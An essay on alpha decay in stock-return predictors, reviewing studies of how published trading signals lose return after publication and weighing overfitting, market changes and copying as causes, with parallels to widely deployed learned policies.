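# Alpha decay as evidence on how learned policies lose value when widely copied

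## What alpha decay is and why it bears on learned policies

Alpha decay is the fall over time in a trading strategy's alpha, the part of its return not explained by the market risks it takes. Economists know most about it from the US stock market. Between 1973 and 2016, leading finance journals published more than two hundred traits that had forecast which shares would do well, and most did worse after publication. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 strategies that trade on these traits and found that the median one earned 0.48% a month through 2005 and 0.19% a month from 2006 on. Among roughly the 3,000 largest companies, the later figure was 0.07%, before trading costs.

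A learned policy is a rule, found from data, that turns observations into actions. Examples include a trading rule found by searching past prices and the programs that set an airline's fares or pick the next video. Developers usually test such a policy while few copies of it are running, before releasing it to many users at once. If those users' actions change the environment, the test results may no longer describe what the policy does. Finance has a long record of trading rules that were found and published, and that many people then used. How much we can learn from that record about learned policies in general depends on why the rules' returns fell.

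### One predictor, from discovery to wide use

Suppose that in 2000 a researcher suspects that when a company's stock of unsold goods shrinks, its shares go on to earn high returns. (The example and all its figures are invented.) If the fall in unsold goods does forecast later returns, it is a predictor. Finance papers also call it an anomaly, because such a pattern should not exist if prices already reflected all public information.

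The researcher takes share prices from 1980 to 1999, ranks 1,000 companies by the trait at the start of each month, buys the top fifth and sells the bottom fifth short. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. This long-short portfolio gains whenever the top fifth does better than the bottom fifth, whether the market rises or falls. Here the top fifth returns 1.30% a month and the bottom fifth 0.70%, so the portfolio earns 0.60%, or 60 basis points (hundredths of one percent). In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff built portfolios this way for 97 real predictors.

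Part of that may simply be pay for bearing risk. Jensen (1967), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, devised alpha to separate the two when judging 115 fund managers:

alpha = portfolio return − [risk-free rate + β × (market return − risk-free rate)]

Here β measures how far the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by one percent. In a long-short portfolio, the short sales fund the purchases, so the investor ties up no money that could have earned the risk-free rate, and only the β term is subtracted from the return. If β is 0.2 and the market beats the risk-free rate by 50 basis points a month, 10 of the 60 basis points compensate the investor for market risk and the other 50 are alpha.

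The researcher will also want to know how much the returns varied. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of that excess return. If the portfolio's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, the monthly ratio is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the yearly ratio, 0.69.

A journal publishes the finding in 2004. Hedge funds read it and build the same portfolio. Their orders push up the prices of companies with shrinking inventories before the predicted gain arrives, so later buyers pay more for the same prospects.

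| Period | Return per month | Alpha per month | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, 1980–1999 | 60 basis points | 50 basis points | 0.69 |
| After the data, before publication | 45 basis points | 35 basis points | 0.52 |
| After publication | 25 basis points | 15 basis points | 0.29 |

The return has dropped by 58%, the same as the average post-publication decline that McLean and Pontiff measured. The final Sharpe ratio is, if anything, too high, since Chen and Welch report a median of 0.11 for the larger companies after 2005.

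While alpha is falling, existing shareholders can earn unusually high returns. A share that pays $10 a year forever and costs $100 returns 10% a year. If new buyers bid it up to $125, existing holders gain 25% at once, and everyone who buys afterwards earns 8% a year. A researcher who averages returns across the jump will overestimate what the strategy now earns. *Understanding Alpha Decay* (Penasse, 2022) estimates that, for the most studied anomalies, such effects make measured alpha differ from true alpha by about 1.4% a year.

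### Two meanings of the term

Traders also use "alpha decay" to mean the speed at which a single forecast loses its predictive power. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013) use it this way in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*. They forecast commodity futures returns from returns over the past five days, twelve months and five years. The five-day signal fades fastest, and they show that an investor who pays transaction costs should give more weight to the slower signals.

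Di Mascio, Lines and Naik (2017), in *Alpha Decay*, measured the same kind of fading in 692 professionally managed portfolios. Newly bought shares earned an average alpha of 36 basis points in the first month, and monthly alpha shrank to zero after a year, with a half-life of about four months. Short-horizon forecasts can lose value within a day. Rasekhschaffe (2026), in *Generative AI for Stock Selection*, had a language model write code for new predictors and fed the results to a machine-learning model that forecasts returns. In one test on options data, the Sharpe ratio was 2.62 on next-day returns and 1.46 when trading started one day later.

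None of these strategies was failing. Their forecasts had gone out of date, as yesterday's weather forecast does even when the forecaster is as good as ever. A whole strategy decays when its new forecasts are worth less than new forecasts used to be. In the warehouse example, the researcher draws up a new ranking every month, but the new rankings of the 2010s earn less than those of the 1990s. From here on, alpha decay means this slow decline of a whole strategy.

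It is easy to slide from one meaning to the other. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how the life of a trading signal shortens as more institutions use AI. They write the half-life as

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the signal's natural rate of fading and δ is the extra fading that AI traders cause. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI the half-life is about 58 months. With 70% of institutions using AI it comes out at about 18, which means that δ supplies more than two thirds of the total rate. But θ enters the model as the speed at which one mispricing closes, while its value comes from the decline of whole strategies after publication, a decline that may already include the effect of copying. The 18 months is the output of a calibrated model and should not be quoted as a measurement.

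### Matching the terms

Ma and Smith (2025), in *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs*, write a trading rule in the standard form of a reinforcement learning policy. The state consists of the current signal, the previous signal and the trader's current position. The two actions are to hold the asset or to be short of it. The reward is the expected gain on the position, minus a fixed cost whenever the trader switches sides. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best one switches only when the signals are strong enough to justify the cost. A learned policy has the same parts but is derived from data, whereas Ma and Smith calculate theirs from assumed equations.

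A trading signal and the rule for acting on it together correspond to a policy, and the strategy's return corresponds to the policy's reward. Traders can measure every strategy's return in the same unit, money, whereas a developer whose model drafts contracts may never learn how the contracts turned out.

Publishing a predictor is only roughly like releasing a model. A journal article describes a method, and each fund builds its own version, choosing its own companies and trading dates. But when a company releases a model, every user gets the same one. Copies of a released model should therefore act more alike than copies of a published predictor, so the record from finance may understate what happens when many copies of a model act together.

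The capital that follows a strategy corresponds to the number of copies of a policy in use. The adoption share, the fraction of users, capital or traffic that follows the policy, is a better measure than a raw count, because one fund with $10 billion moves prices far more than ten thousand people with $100 each. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026), a mathematical framework for forecasts that alter what they forecast, represents this share by a single number between 0 and 1. The number can rise without any copying, because two funds that search the same data with similar methods can end up holding the same stocks without knowing of each other.

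### Three reasons for a decline

The warehouse predictor is hypothetical, so we can choose why its monthly alpha fell by 35 basis points. We will assume that 15 of those were luck in the original data, 8 disappeared because trading became faster and cheaper for everyone, and 12 disappeared because funds copied the strategy.

The luck is overfitting. The researcher mistook a chance pattern for a lasting one, which inflated the measured performance. Over 240 months, a worthless strategy whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3% will typically average about 19 basis points a month above or below zero. Someone who tries a hundred unrelated worthless traits and keeps the best can expect it to show nearly 50 basis points a month. That gain vanishes out-of-sample, in data that played no part in the search, whether or not anyone else has heard of the strategy.

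The world can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. US exchanges switched from quoting prices in fractions to quoting them in cents in 2001, and computers took over much of the trading over the following years. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, summarises a 2024 paper in which Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues associate 61% of the decay in 204 long-short strategies with increases in market liquidity, especially from the change to decimal prices. This association does not establish the cause. Changes in liquidity are also hard to separate from copying because, as Chen and Welch point out, cheaper trading made it easier to act on published signals.

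The remaining cause is copying. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the researcher had not published the finding. The luck would still have run out and the exchanges would still have changed, so alpha would have fallen from 50 to 27 basis points. It actually fell to 15, so copying accounts for the other 12 basis points.

Only that gap of 12 basis points is evidence about copying, because the other 23 would have disappeared even for a single secret user. Someone who blamed the whole decline on release would overstate the effect of copying nearly threefold. An outside observer of a real strategy sees only the fall from 50 basis points to 15. In *Understanding Alpha Decay*, Penasse reserves the term for a fall in response to an anomaly becoming widely known. That definition assumes too much for a term that has to cover declines of unknown origin.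 Crowding occurs when many traders hold similar positions because they follow similar signals. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists changes in risk premia, volatility, trading costs and the make-up of the sample, along with chance, as things that can look the same as crowding.

A case close to AI shows how hard it can be to tell why a strategy lost value. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tracks the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that uses TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, from early 2023 to early 2025, and marks the release dates of the model and its successor. The ratio declined steadily, with no abrupt change at either date. The paper attributes the decline to the market gradually absorbing such forecasts. That may be right, but a change in market conditions could also have produced a steady decline through both releases.

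Wide use may not lower returns at all. McLean and Pontiff present an argument from the economist John Cochrane that if a predictor's return fairly compensates investors for a risk they dislike, reading about it gives them no reason to buy, so the return should survive publication. Decay is expected when the return comes from mispricing, because informed buyers can remove a gain that depends on other people's mistakes.

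### Why look at finance

Few other fields offer so many learned rules with known publication dates. McLean and Pontiff's average predictor has 323 months of original data, followed by 56 months before publication and 156 months after it. The middle period is useful because overfitting should already show there, but most traders have not yet heard of the finding. *Documentation for Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing Data* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2024) provides monthly returns for about 200 predictors through 2023, all in the same unit.

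The original results can also be reproduced. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2021), Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% were significant again. This makes coding errors an unlikely explanation for the later declines. It is much weaker evidence against overfitting, because a chance pattern will reappear whenever someone tests the same years of data again.

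Finance is different because traders compete for the same gain. If a share worth $101 sells for $100, there is one dollar to gain, and each buyer leaves less of it for the next. Di Mascio and colleagues see signs of this in the portfolios they studied, where newly bought shares earned lower alpha if more analysts followed the company. They used the number of analysts as a proxy for the number of informed rivals.

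William Sharpe argued that, before costs, the average actively managed dollar must earn the same as the average passively managed one, so one trader's gain over the market is another's shortfall. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that this holds only if the market portfolio never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, so even passive investors have to trade, and active managers as a group can come out ahead. This loosens the limit on their collective gains, but traders still compete over any particular mispricing.

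Many learned policies face no such rivalry. A spelling corrector, for example, works just as well when a million people use it. Other policies fall in between. Schmitt names online advertising, pricing, recommender systems, platform labour and cybersecurity as areas where forecasts feed back into the data. Machine-learning researchers study this feedback as performative prediction, and it can arise even where users are not competing.

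## What happens to the returns of trading signals after publication

Most later work on alpha decay starts from McLean and Pontiff's 2016 article in the *Journal of Finance*. They took trading signals from academic papers, rebuilt a portfolio for each one, and compared its returns before and after the signal was published. They found that returns fell by an average of 58%.

### The predictors and the three periods

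McLean and Pontiff searched finance, accounting and economics journals for traits that forecast which shares would do better than others, and asked colleagues for any they had missed. A trait qualified if it had passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance and anyone could compute it from public data. They found 97 such traits in 80 studies. These include market data such as past returns, measures from company accounts such as debt relative to assets, and events such as a change in an analyst's recommendation.

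Most of their portfolios use the top and bottom fifths of shares, as in the warehouse example, and almost all weight companies equally, regardless of size. They did not try to copy each paper exactly. For example, they used S&P's credit downgrades because their database lacked Moody's. In the rebuilt versions, 12 of the 97 predictors had a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) below 1.5 in the original data, where a value of about 2 passes the 5% test. They kept these 12 in the main results.

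Each predictor has its own three periods. The original sample covers the data in the original paper. The waiting period runs from the end of those data to the journal's cover date, and the post-publication period runs from that date to 2013.

### The size of the decline

To measure the declines, McLean and Pontiff fitted one equation to 51,851 monthly returns:

R = α + β₁ × S + β₂ × P + e

R is one predictor's return in one month. S equals 1 during the waiting period and 0 otherwise, P equals 1 after publication and 0 otherwise, and e is the part of the return the equation leaves unexplained. Each predictor has its own α, called a fixed effect, which is its normal return in the original sample. β₁ and β₂ therefore measure how far predictors' returns fall below their own earlier level. Without fixed effects, the equation could show a drop after publation even though no single predictor had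 changed, if the weakest predictors happened to have the longest records after publication.

The estimates were −15.0 basis points a month for β₁ and −33.7 for β₂. Returns averaged 58.2 basis points a month in the original sample, so they were 26% lower in the waiting period and 58% lower after publication. Both declines are measured from the original average, so the 33.7 includes any part of the original return that was due to luck and disappeared before publication.

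Simple averages give slightly different percentages.

| Period | Average return | Decline in the averages | Decline in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 58.2 | | |
| Waiting period | 40.2 | 18.0 (31%) | 15.0 (26%) |
| After publication | 26.4 | 31.8 (55%) | 33.7 (58%) |

The simple averages count all predictors equally, while the regression gives more weight to predictors with more months of data. Suppose one predictor lost 40 basis points over 240 months after publication and another lost 10 over 24 months. Counting them equally gives an average loss of 25 basis points, and weighting them by months gives 37.

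Neither method removes much of the uncertainty. The standard errors are 7.7 basis points for the waiting period and 9.0 for the period after publication. The 95% range for the decline in the waiting period is therefore zero to about half of the original return, which makes that decline borderline statistically significant. The range for the decline after publication is 28% to 88%, so returns clearly fell but did not vanish, and the 58% is a rough figure. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, similarly conclude from the short waiting periods that luck and similar biases could account for anything between 0% and 46% of published returns.

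### How much of the decline could be luck

Even so, McLean and Pontiff used the two declines to put bounds on the effects of overfitting and publication. They group overfitting with related problems, such as choosing a method because it gives a good result, under the term "statistical bias." Any return that came from this bias should disappear once the original sample ends. Returns fell by 26% between the end of the sample and publication, but some investors could have started trading early, because academics present their work at conferences and circulate drafts before publication. If that trading lowered returns, it accounts for part of the decline, so 26% is an upper bound on the loss from bias.

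After publication, the loss is 58%. Bias contributes no more to this than to the loss before publication, because returns that were inflated by luck in the original sample fall as soon as the sample ends. Subtracting the largest possible bias, 26%, leaves 32%, which McLean and Pontiff read as a lower bound on the effect of investors trading on the research. If bias were 10%, the trading effect would be 48%. Chen and Zimmermann report that other methods, which compare the t-statistics in the literature with those expected by chance, put bias at 10% to 15%.

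The 32% estimate is imprecise. The two declines differ by 18.7 basis points, with a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% range of very roughly 4% to 60% of the original return. The argument also depends on two assumptions that could be wrong.

Treating 26% as an upper bound on bias assumes that early trading lowers returns. In a January 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff noted that early trading can temporarily raise returns, because new buyers push up the prices of shares that the portfolio already holds. Returns in the waiting period before publication would then be inflated, and the bias could exceed 26%. A later draft contained some sign of this effect. Among predictors whose portfolios change slowly, returns rose by 21% in the first year after publication, while across all predictors they fell by 16%. The pattern reversed in the second year, and the estimates were noisy.

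The argument also assumes that nothing else reduced returns between the waiting period and the years after publication, but trading was generally cheaper in those later years. McLean and Pontiff tried several corrections. When they added a steady time trend and a break in 1993, the decline after publication was still 36.2 basis points. A stricter version compared predictors only with others in the same month, which removed the effect of anything that influenced them all equally. The declines were then 17.9 basis points in the waiting period and 31.0 after publication.

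McLean and Pontiff stress that 31.0 basis points is still 53% of the original return. But the bounding argument relies on the gap between the two declines, which shrank to 13.1 basis points, or 23% of the original return. The 32% is therefore a lower bound only if one accepts the simpler comparison.

The timing of the decline fits better with investors gradually learning about the research than with luck as the main cause. Returns in the first 12 months after the original sample were about the same as before. They then dropped by more than 20 basis points and stayed there until two years after publication. They were 41 and 43 basis points below the original level in the third and fourth years, 20 below in the fifth, and 34 below after that. If luck were the main cause, the largest drop should have come at the start. Each yearly figure is based on little data, though, and the rise in the fifth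 year is probably noise.

McLean and Pontiff found evidence that publication reduces a signal's return but doesn't eliminate it. Part of that return may survive because trading against a mispricing is costly and risky.

### Signs that investors used the research

Lower returns do not show who was trading, so McLean and Pontiff looked for other signs of copying. Only some of these signs would be hard to explain if nobody had acted on the papers.

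Trading volume in the shares that each portfolio bought or sold rose to 9% above its original level during the waiting period and to 19% above it after publication, after adjusting for the general growth of trading. If investors were not copying the signals, there would be no obvious reason for volume to rise faster in these shares than in others once a paper appeared. The early rise suggests that some investors knew of the findings before publication, as the bounding argument assumes. But volume alone does not show whether they were following the signal, because every trade has both a buyer and a seller.

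Short selling is more informative because it shows which way investors are betting. In the original samples, investors already sold short slightly more of the stocks with low predicted returns than of those with high predicted returns, a difference of 0.14% of shares outstanding. The difference was 0.17 percentage points larger in the waiting period than in the original samples, and 0.32 points larger after publication, which roughly tripled it. If nobody had copied the predictors, the difference would have grown only in line with short selling in general. Some of the increase may reflect that general trend, because short selling grew over these decades and this is the only test of trading activity in which McLean and Pontiff did not compare predictors within the same month.

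They also found that publication changed which portfolios a predictor moved with. Before publication, a 1% gain on other unpublished predictors went with a 0.75% gain on the predictor itself, while returns on published predictors made no difference. After publication, a 1% gain on unpublished predictors went with a gain of only 0.07%, and a 1% gain on published ones went with a gain of 0.64%. Copying would explain this well, because funds that follow published research hold many of these portfolios at once and buy or sell them together when clients add or withdraw money.

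If nobody had read the papers, a signal's publication date should not affect which other portfolios its returns move with. But the two comparison groups also changed size over time. Most of the 97 predictors were unpublished in the early decades, and most had been published by 2013. An average of many portfolios tracks their shared movements better than an average of a few, so the correlation could have shifted somewhat towards the published group without any copying.

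Predictors with higher returns in the original sample lost more after publication. A predictor that earned about 98 basis points a month in that sample, one standard deviation above the average, lost roughly 22 basis points more than the average predictor. Investors rushing to the most profitable signals would produce this pattern, but so would luck, because the highest past returns tend to include the most luck. The extra loss was already 21 basis points in the waiting period before publication, so hardly any of it arose afterward.

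The fitted line implies that strong and weak predictors both lost about 55% of their original return. When McLean and Pontiff measured declines as percentages in May 2013, neither the Sharpe ratio nor the t-statistic in the original sample forecast which predictors would decline most. Academic citations didn't help much either, although a widely cited paper presumably has more readers.

Predictors that are cheap to trade should also lose more, because copying them costs less. McLean and Pontiff used several measures of trading cost, including company size, the gap between buying and selling prices, the dollar value of trading, and the part of a share's volatility that investors cannot hedge with industry portfolios. Predictors that were cheaper to trade had lower returns after publication. On most measures, however, their returns were already lower before publication, and the decline in basis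 points was not significantly larger.

The exception was the dollar value of trading. If a predictor's shares ranked ten percentiles higher on this measure, its return fell by about 11 basis points more after publication. Without copying, publication should not have reduced returns more for heavily traded shares. This result is more direct evidence of copying than the general link between low costs and low returns, which could mean that professionals had exploited the low-cost opportunities before academics wrote about them.

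Together, the short selling and the shift in co-movement strongly suggest that some people used the research, but they do not show how many of the 33.7 basis points disappeared as a result.

### How the estimate moved between drafts

McLean and Pontiff's 2013 drafts put the declines at about 10% and 35%. Before publication, they raised these estimates to 25% and 56% in an intermediate draft, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Returns Predictability?*

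| Version | Predictors | Decline in waiting period | Decline after publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 drafts | 82 | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Intermediate draft | 95 | 25% | 56% | 31 points |
| Published article | 97 | 26% | 58% | 32 points |

The 2013 drafts used fewer predictors and a different method. They divided each return by the predictor's original average before comparing periods, and excluded 10 of the 82 predictors because the original result did not replicate. That exclusion probably explains little of the change. When McLean and Pontiff dropped the 12 weakest predictors from the final version, the declines changed only slightly, to 28% and 59%.

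Even within the May 2013 draft, the estimated declines in returns depended on how McLean and Pontiff built the portfolios. Buying the top fifth of shares and selling the bottom fifth gave a decline of 1.5% between the end of the original sample and publication, and 35% after publication. Weighting every share by the strength of its trait gave 20% and 42%. Averaging the trait-weighted results predictor by predictor gave 22% and 49%. The estimate of statistical bias thus ranged from 1.5% to 22%, although the underlying research papers were the same.

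The supporting evidence also changed. In the 2013 version, the difference in short selling appeared to have grown ninefold, compared with threefold in the final article. The volatility of the shares rose after publication in the 2013 version but fell in the final article.

The difference between the two declines was steadier, staying between 22 and 33 percentage points in all of these versions. Some stability is expected, since the versions share most of their data and would all share any bias from using publication dates. Still, it suggests that finding an extra decline after publication does not depend on one particular method. The exact split between bias and publication varies with the method, so 26% and 32% are rough estimates.

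As a robustness check, McLean and Pontiff replaced the journal date with the date a paper first appeared on SSRN, a website for working papers, if that was earlier. The results hardly changed. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because in the 2013 data the new dates moved only about 800 monthly returns into a post-publication group of nearly 10,000, which made a large change unlikely.

### Larger and newer samples

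Later researchers have repeated the analysis with about twice as many predictors. Chen and Zimmermann found that 207 predictors kept 74% of their original return in the first three years after the original samples ended, which matches the 26% decline. Their collection includes most of the predictors in the 2016 article, so the match is mainly a check on the calculations. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) puts the decline after publication at roughly 50%. Given the uncertainty in the original estimate of 58%, "about half" is a better summary.

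In the most recent update, by Chen and Welch, the median signal's return fell by about 60% after 2005 across all companies. Among the largest companies it fell by 73%, from 26 basis points a month to 7. This steeper fall fits the idea that investors copy signals most where trading is cheap. It also shows how much the older averages depend on very small companies, which count as much as large ones in equally weighted portfolios.

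Chen and Welch then asked whether some predictors still work among large companies. If every true return were zero, the t-statistics would have a variance of 1 from chance alone. Their variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of the spread reflects real differences between predictors. The best performer earned 66 basis points a month, but its expected return was 6 basis points after they adjusted for luck. Assuming that all the predictors share a small positive return raises that estimate to 13 basis points. Either way, an investor in large companies could hardly have told the signals that still worked from the lucky ones.

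These newer figures cannot replace McLean and Pontiff's three periods, because Chen and Welch divide the data by calendar date. Their later period combines the effects of publication with those of faster and cheaper trading. It also includes some months before publication, since some predictors appeared in journals as late as 2016.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for patterns in past returns. The signals it picked did not come from journals, but they also kept about half of their return after the original sample periods. If signals without a journal article decline just as much as published ones, the 32% may overstate the effect of publication.

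## How much of the decline is due to copying

The strongest challenge to the view that copying caused most of the decline comes from the 29,000 accounting ratios in Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann's *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022). Its seriousness depends on whether those ratios can be fairly compared with published predictors.

### Signals that no journal published

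The ratios come from 241 items in company accounts, such as inventories and debt, plus each company's market value. A computer divided these items by one another, and divided each item's change over the year by the previous year's value of another item. Chen and colleagues used no theory about which ratios should matter.

For each of 173 published predictors, the researchers kept every ratio whose t-statistic was above 2 or below -2 in the years the original paper had studied. About 6,000 ratios typically passed. Only about 1,300 would have passed by chance, so most of the 6,000 probably held some real information. The researchers then averaged the returns of these ratios and tracked that average alongside the published predictor in later years.

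The quantitative trader Varma reports in *The Emperor Has No Alpha* that, in the December 2025 revision of the paper, published predictors kept 56% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 50% or 51%. Earlier drafts put the two groups about two percentage points apart. The figure for published predictors depends partly on weighting. In one draft it was 53% when every month since the end of the sample counted equally, and 57% when every monthly return did. Which group did better also depends on how returns are adjusted for risk. Published predictors kept more of their alpha after an adjustment for market risk (60% against 52%), but the mined ratios kept more after a further adjustment for company size, value and momentum.

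Chen and colleagues also ran the search on companies' ticker symbols, which should contain no information about returns. They formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in the symbols, for example by buying every company whose symbol starts with A and selling short every company whose symbol starts with B. The portfolios that passed the same test earned roughly zero afterwards. The accounting ratios lost half their returns, but they should have lost all of them if they had passed through luck alone.

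Another of their tests shows the most that luck could have contributed to past returns. Each June they sorted the ratios into five groups by average return over the past 30 years, then measured the return over the next year. The group with the most negative returns, which an investor could exploit by swapping the purchases and short sales, averaged −59 basis points a month over the 30 years and −49 over the next year. Any luck in the 30-year average should be gone by the following year, so it made up at most 17% of the original figure. But when larger companies were given more weight, the same group's average return shrank by 57%. The average t-statistic in that version was only about 2, compared with 4 when companies were weighted equally, so luck could explain much more of the original return.

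### Why the ratios are a flawed control group

Copying might have reduced the returns of the unpublished ratios too. Let L be the loss from luck, G the loss from general changes in the market, and C the loss that copying inflicts on a published predictor, all as percentages of the original return. Let s be the fraction of C that spills over onto the mined ratios. Then

loss of published predictors = L(published) + G + C

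loss of mined ratios = L(mined) + G + s × C

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = L(published) − L(mined) + (1 − s) × C

The December figures make this difference about −6 points, since published predictors lost 44% and the ratios about 50%. That one number cannot pin down three unknowns. Both of the following invented divisions reproduce it:

| Cause | Published, with copying | Mined, with copying | Published, no copying | Mined, no copying |
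|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 9 | 25 | 9 | 15 |
| General change | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Copying | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | 44 | 50 | 44 | 50 |

In the version with copying, half of the effect of copying spills over to the mined group, and extra luck in that group hides the rest. Both assumptions are plausible. A t-statistic cutoff of 2 alone lets in more lucky results than journals do, because the typical published predictor has a t-statistic near 4. Spillover is likely because an unpublished ratio, such as the change in inventories divided by last year's debt, can pick out many of the same shares as a published one. A fund that trades on the warehouse predictor will push up the prices of many of the shares this ratio favours, even if the fund has never computed it.

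The ratios with the highest t-statistics fall into themes known from the literature, including investment, share issuance and inventory growth. Funds may also have crowded into some of the unpublished ratios after finding them in the same accounts.

But spillover is probably far from complete. Among the mined strategies, more than 80% of the pairwise correlations were between −0.25 and 0.25, so the strategies cannot all be near-copies of the same few published signals. The comparison is good evidence that appearing in a journal makes little difference to how much a signal's returns fall, but it is much weaker evidence about copying, because traders can crowd into a signal without reading about it.

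### When the decline happened

In principle, the timing of the decline could separate the causes. A decline due to luck begins before publication has any effect, while cheaper trading should affect many signals at about the same time, whatever their publication dates.

Chen and colleagues searched the data from 1963 to 1980, when journals had published only a handful of these predictors. They took the 20 accounting items whose ratios had the highest average t-statistics and followed them to 2023. Returns averaged 104% of their original level from 1981 to 2004 and 35% from 2005 on. Ratios built on the change in inventories earned 66 basis points a month in the original years, about 81 from 1981 to 2004, and about 15 afterwards.

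Overfitting cannot explain this pattern, because returns that came from luck would have vanished in 1981. But these were the strongest signals in the data, and luck may account for more of the typical published predictor's returns.

The timing of the decline also fits poorly with when individual signals were published. Four of the ratios relate to earnings surprises, which Foster, Olsen and Shevlin wrote about in 1984. These ratios kept 107% of their original return through 2004 and 39% afterward, so publication alone does not seem to have been enough to set off the decline. Pontiff and Woodgate did not publish on share issuance until 2008, yet most of the ratios in that group also lost much of their return after 2004. This suggests that a common cause weakened old and new signals at about the same time. One candidate is cheaper trading. Another is the growth of funds that trade on many signals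 at once, which would count as copying.

For the published predictors, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of dating the decline:

| Dividing line | Average date | Return before | Return after | Predictors that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the paper's sample | February 2000 | 72 | 37 | 85% |
| Spread of high-speed internet | December 2004 | 71 | 31 | 88% |
| Date that best fits each predictor | March 2001 | 80 | 25 | 82% |

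Returns are in basis points a month. The third method will always show a large drop because it uses the date that fits best. The other two give almost the same result, although they represent different causes.

Returns on individual predictors are too noisy to show how much of the decline is due to copying. A typical long-short return has a monthly standard deviation of 350 basis points, so an average over 60 months has a standard error of 350 / √60, or about 45 basis points. A predictor that earned 70 basis points a month could lose half its return without five years of data revealing it. Chen and colleagues accept that this noise makes it hard to separate the effects of publication from those of technological change, according to the conclusion of their paper's December revision, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2026) in a post named after the paper, *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict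 Stock Returns?*

Pooling the predictors gives more precise estimates. In one regression, Chen and colleagues scaled every predictor's original return to 100 and allowed for two drops, one at the end of that predictor's sample and one at the end of 2004. For predictors that the original papers had not attributed to risk, nearly all of the decline was associated with the 2004 date. The first drop was 3 points (standard error 13), and the second was 57 points (standard error 15).

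This appears to contradict McLean and Pontiff, whose estimate of the decline after publication barely changed when they compared predictors within the same month. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, also found that the US decline survived such a comparison. Comparing predictors within the same month seems a better guide to the effect of publication than the regression with a drop in 2004, which makes no such comparison. The effects of the post-sample and post-2004 periods are also hard to separate in that regression, because the average sample ended in 2000 and most of the later data come after 2004.

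Even a comparison within the same month can be misleading if cheaper trading affected published predictors more than others. Some independent evidence suggests that trading conditions mattered. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Worldwide Attenuated in the Recent Era* (2018) describes a 2014 study in which Chordia and colleagues found that rising liquidity had significantly reduced the returns investors could earn from US anomalies.

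### Which predictors lost the most

A different approach is to ask what the worst-hit predictors had in common. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published strategies and kept the 60 that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original data. Falck and Rej worked at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm, which has an obvious interest in knowing which published strategies will last. They measured decay as

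q = Sharpe ratio after publication / Sharpe ratio in the original data

The median q was 0.55, so the typical strategy lost nearly half of its risk-adjusted return. To see why some lost more than others, the study measured how easily investors could trade each strategy and how likely it was to be overfitted. The trading measures included the size and liquidity of the companies involved and how long the strategy held its shares. The overfitting measures included the number of steps needed to compute the signal and how far the Sharpe ratio fell without the 0.1% of share positions that had contributed most each month.

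The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in q. The combined overfitting measure explained 15% by itself, and together with the year it explained 45%. The trading measures explained 11% on their own, but adding them to the other two raised the total only to 47%.

Copying may still matter, because the regression explains only differences between strategies, and a cause that affects them all equally produces no differences. For example, four strategies might lose 30, 40, 50 and 60 points, with copying taking 30 points from each and luck accounting for the rest. A measure of luck would then explain all the variation between them, although luck caused only 60 of the 180 points lost.

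The trading measures are also indirect. They describe how easy it would be to copy a strategy but don't measure how much money followed it. Falck and colleagues warn that better measures could change the ranking, and conclude that overfitting and copying both contributed to the decline.

Publication year is the best single predictor of decay, and the hardest to interpret. In the study's simplest equation, a strategy published in 1995 should keep about 75% of its Sharpe ratio, and one published in 2005 about 25%. Overfitting could explain this gap. If the number of real patterns is limited, later researchers have to search harder and will publish more false ones. Signals did become more complicated over time, which fits this explanation. Copying could also explain the gap, because hedge funds grew and could move into newly published strategies faster.

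A third possibility is that returns fell because of general changes over time, such as the spread of high-speed internet. The US data end in 2014, so a strategy published in 1990 had about 15 years of results before high-speed internet spread and about ten years after, while one published in 2005 had only the later years. The newer strategy would then look worse even if publication had no effect and luck was constant.

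Falck and colleagues suspected that returns fell too fast for copying to be the cause. The drop began about a year and a half before publication, but they note that drafts were already circulating by then, which would give traders time to act. Overfitting doesn't fit the timing well either. For McLean and Pontiff's predictors, the average gap between the end of the data and publication was 56 months. If the gap was similar for the strategies Falck and colleagues studied, returns inflated by overfitting should have fallen about three years before the drop began.

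### The same predictors in other countries

Most of the original papers used US data, but anyone can read them and apply the same rules elsewhere. Jacobs and Müller tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets, using data from 1980 to 2015. In each country they built long-short portfolios from the top and bottom fifths of shares, excluding companies worth less than $10 million.

| Period | United States | Other countries |
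|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 74 | 37 to 48 |
| Waiting period | 47 | 44 to 60 |
| After publication | 29 | 42 to 56 |

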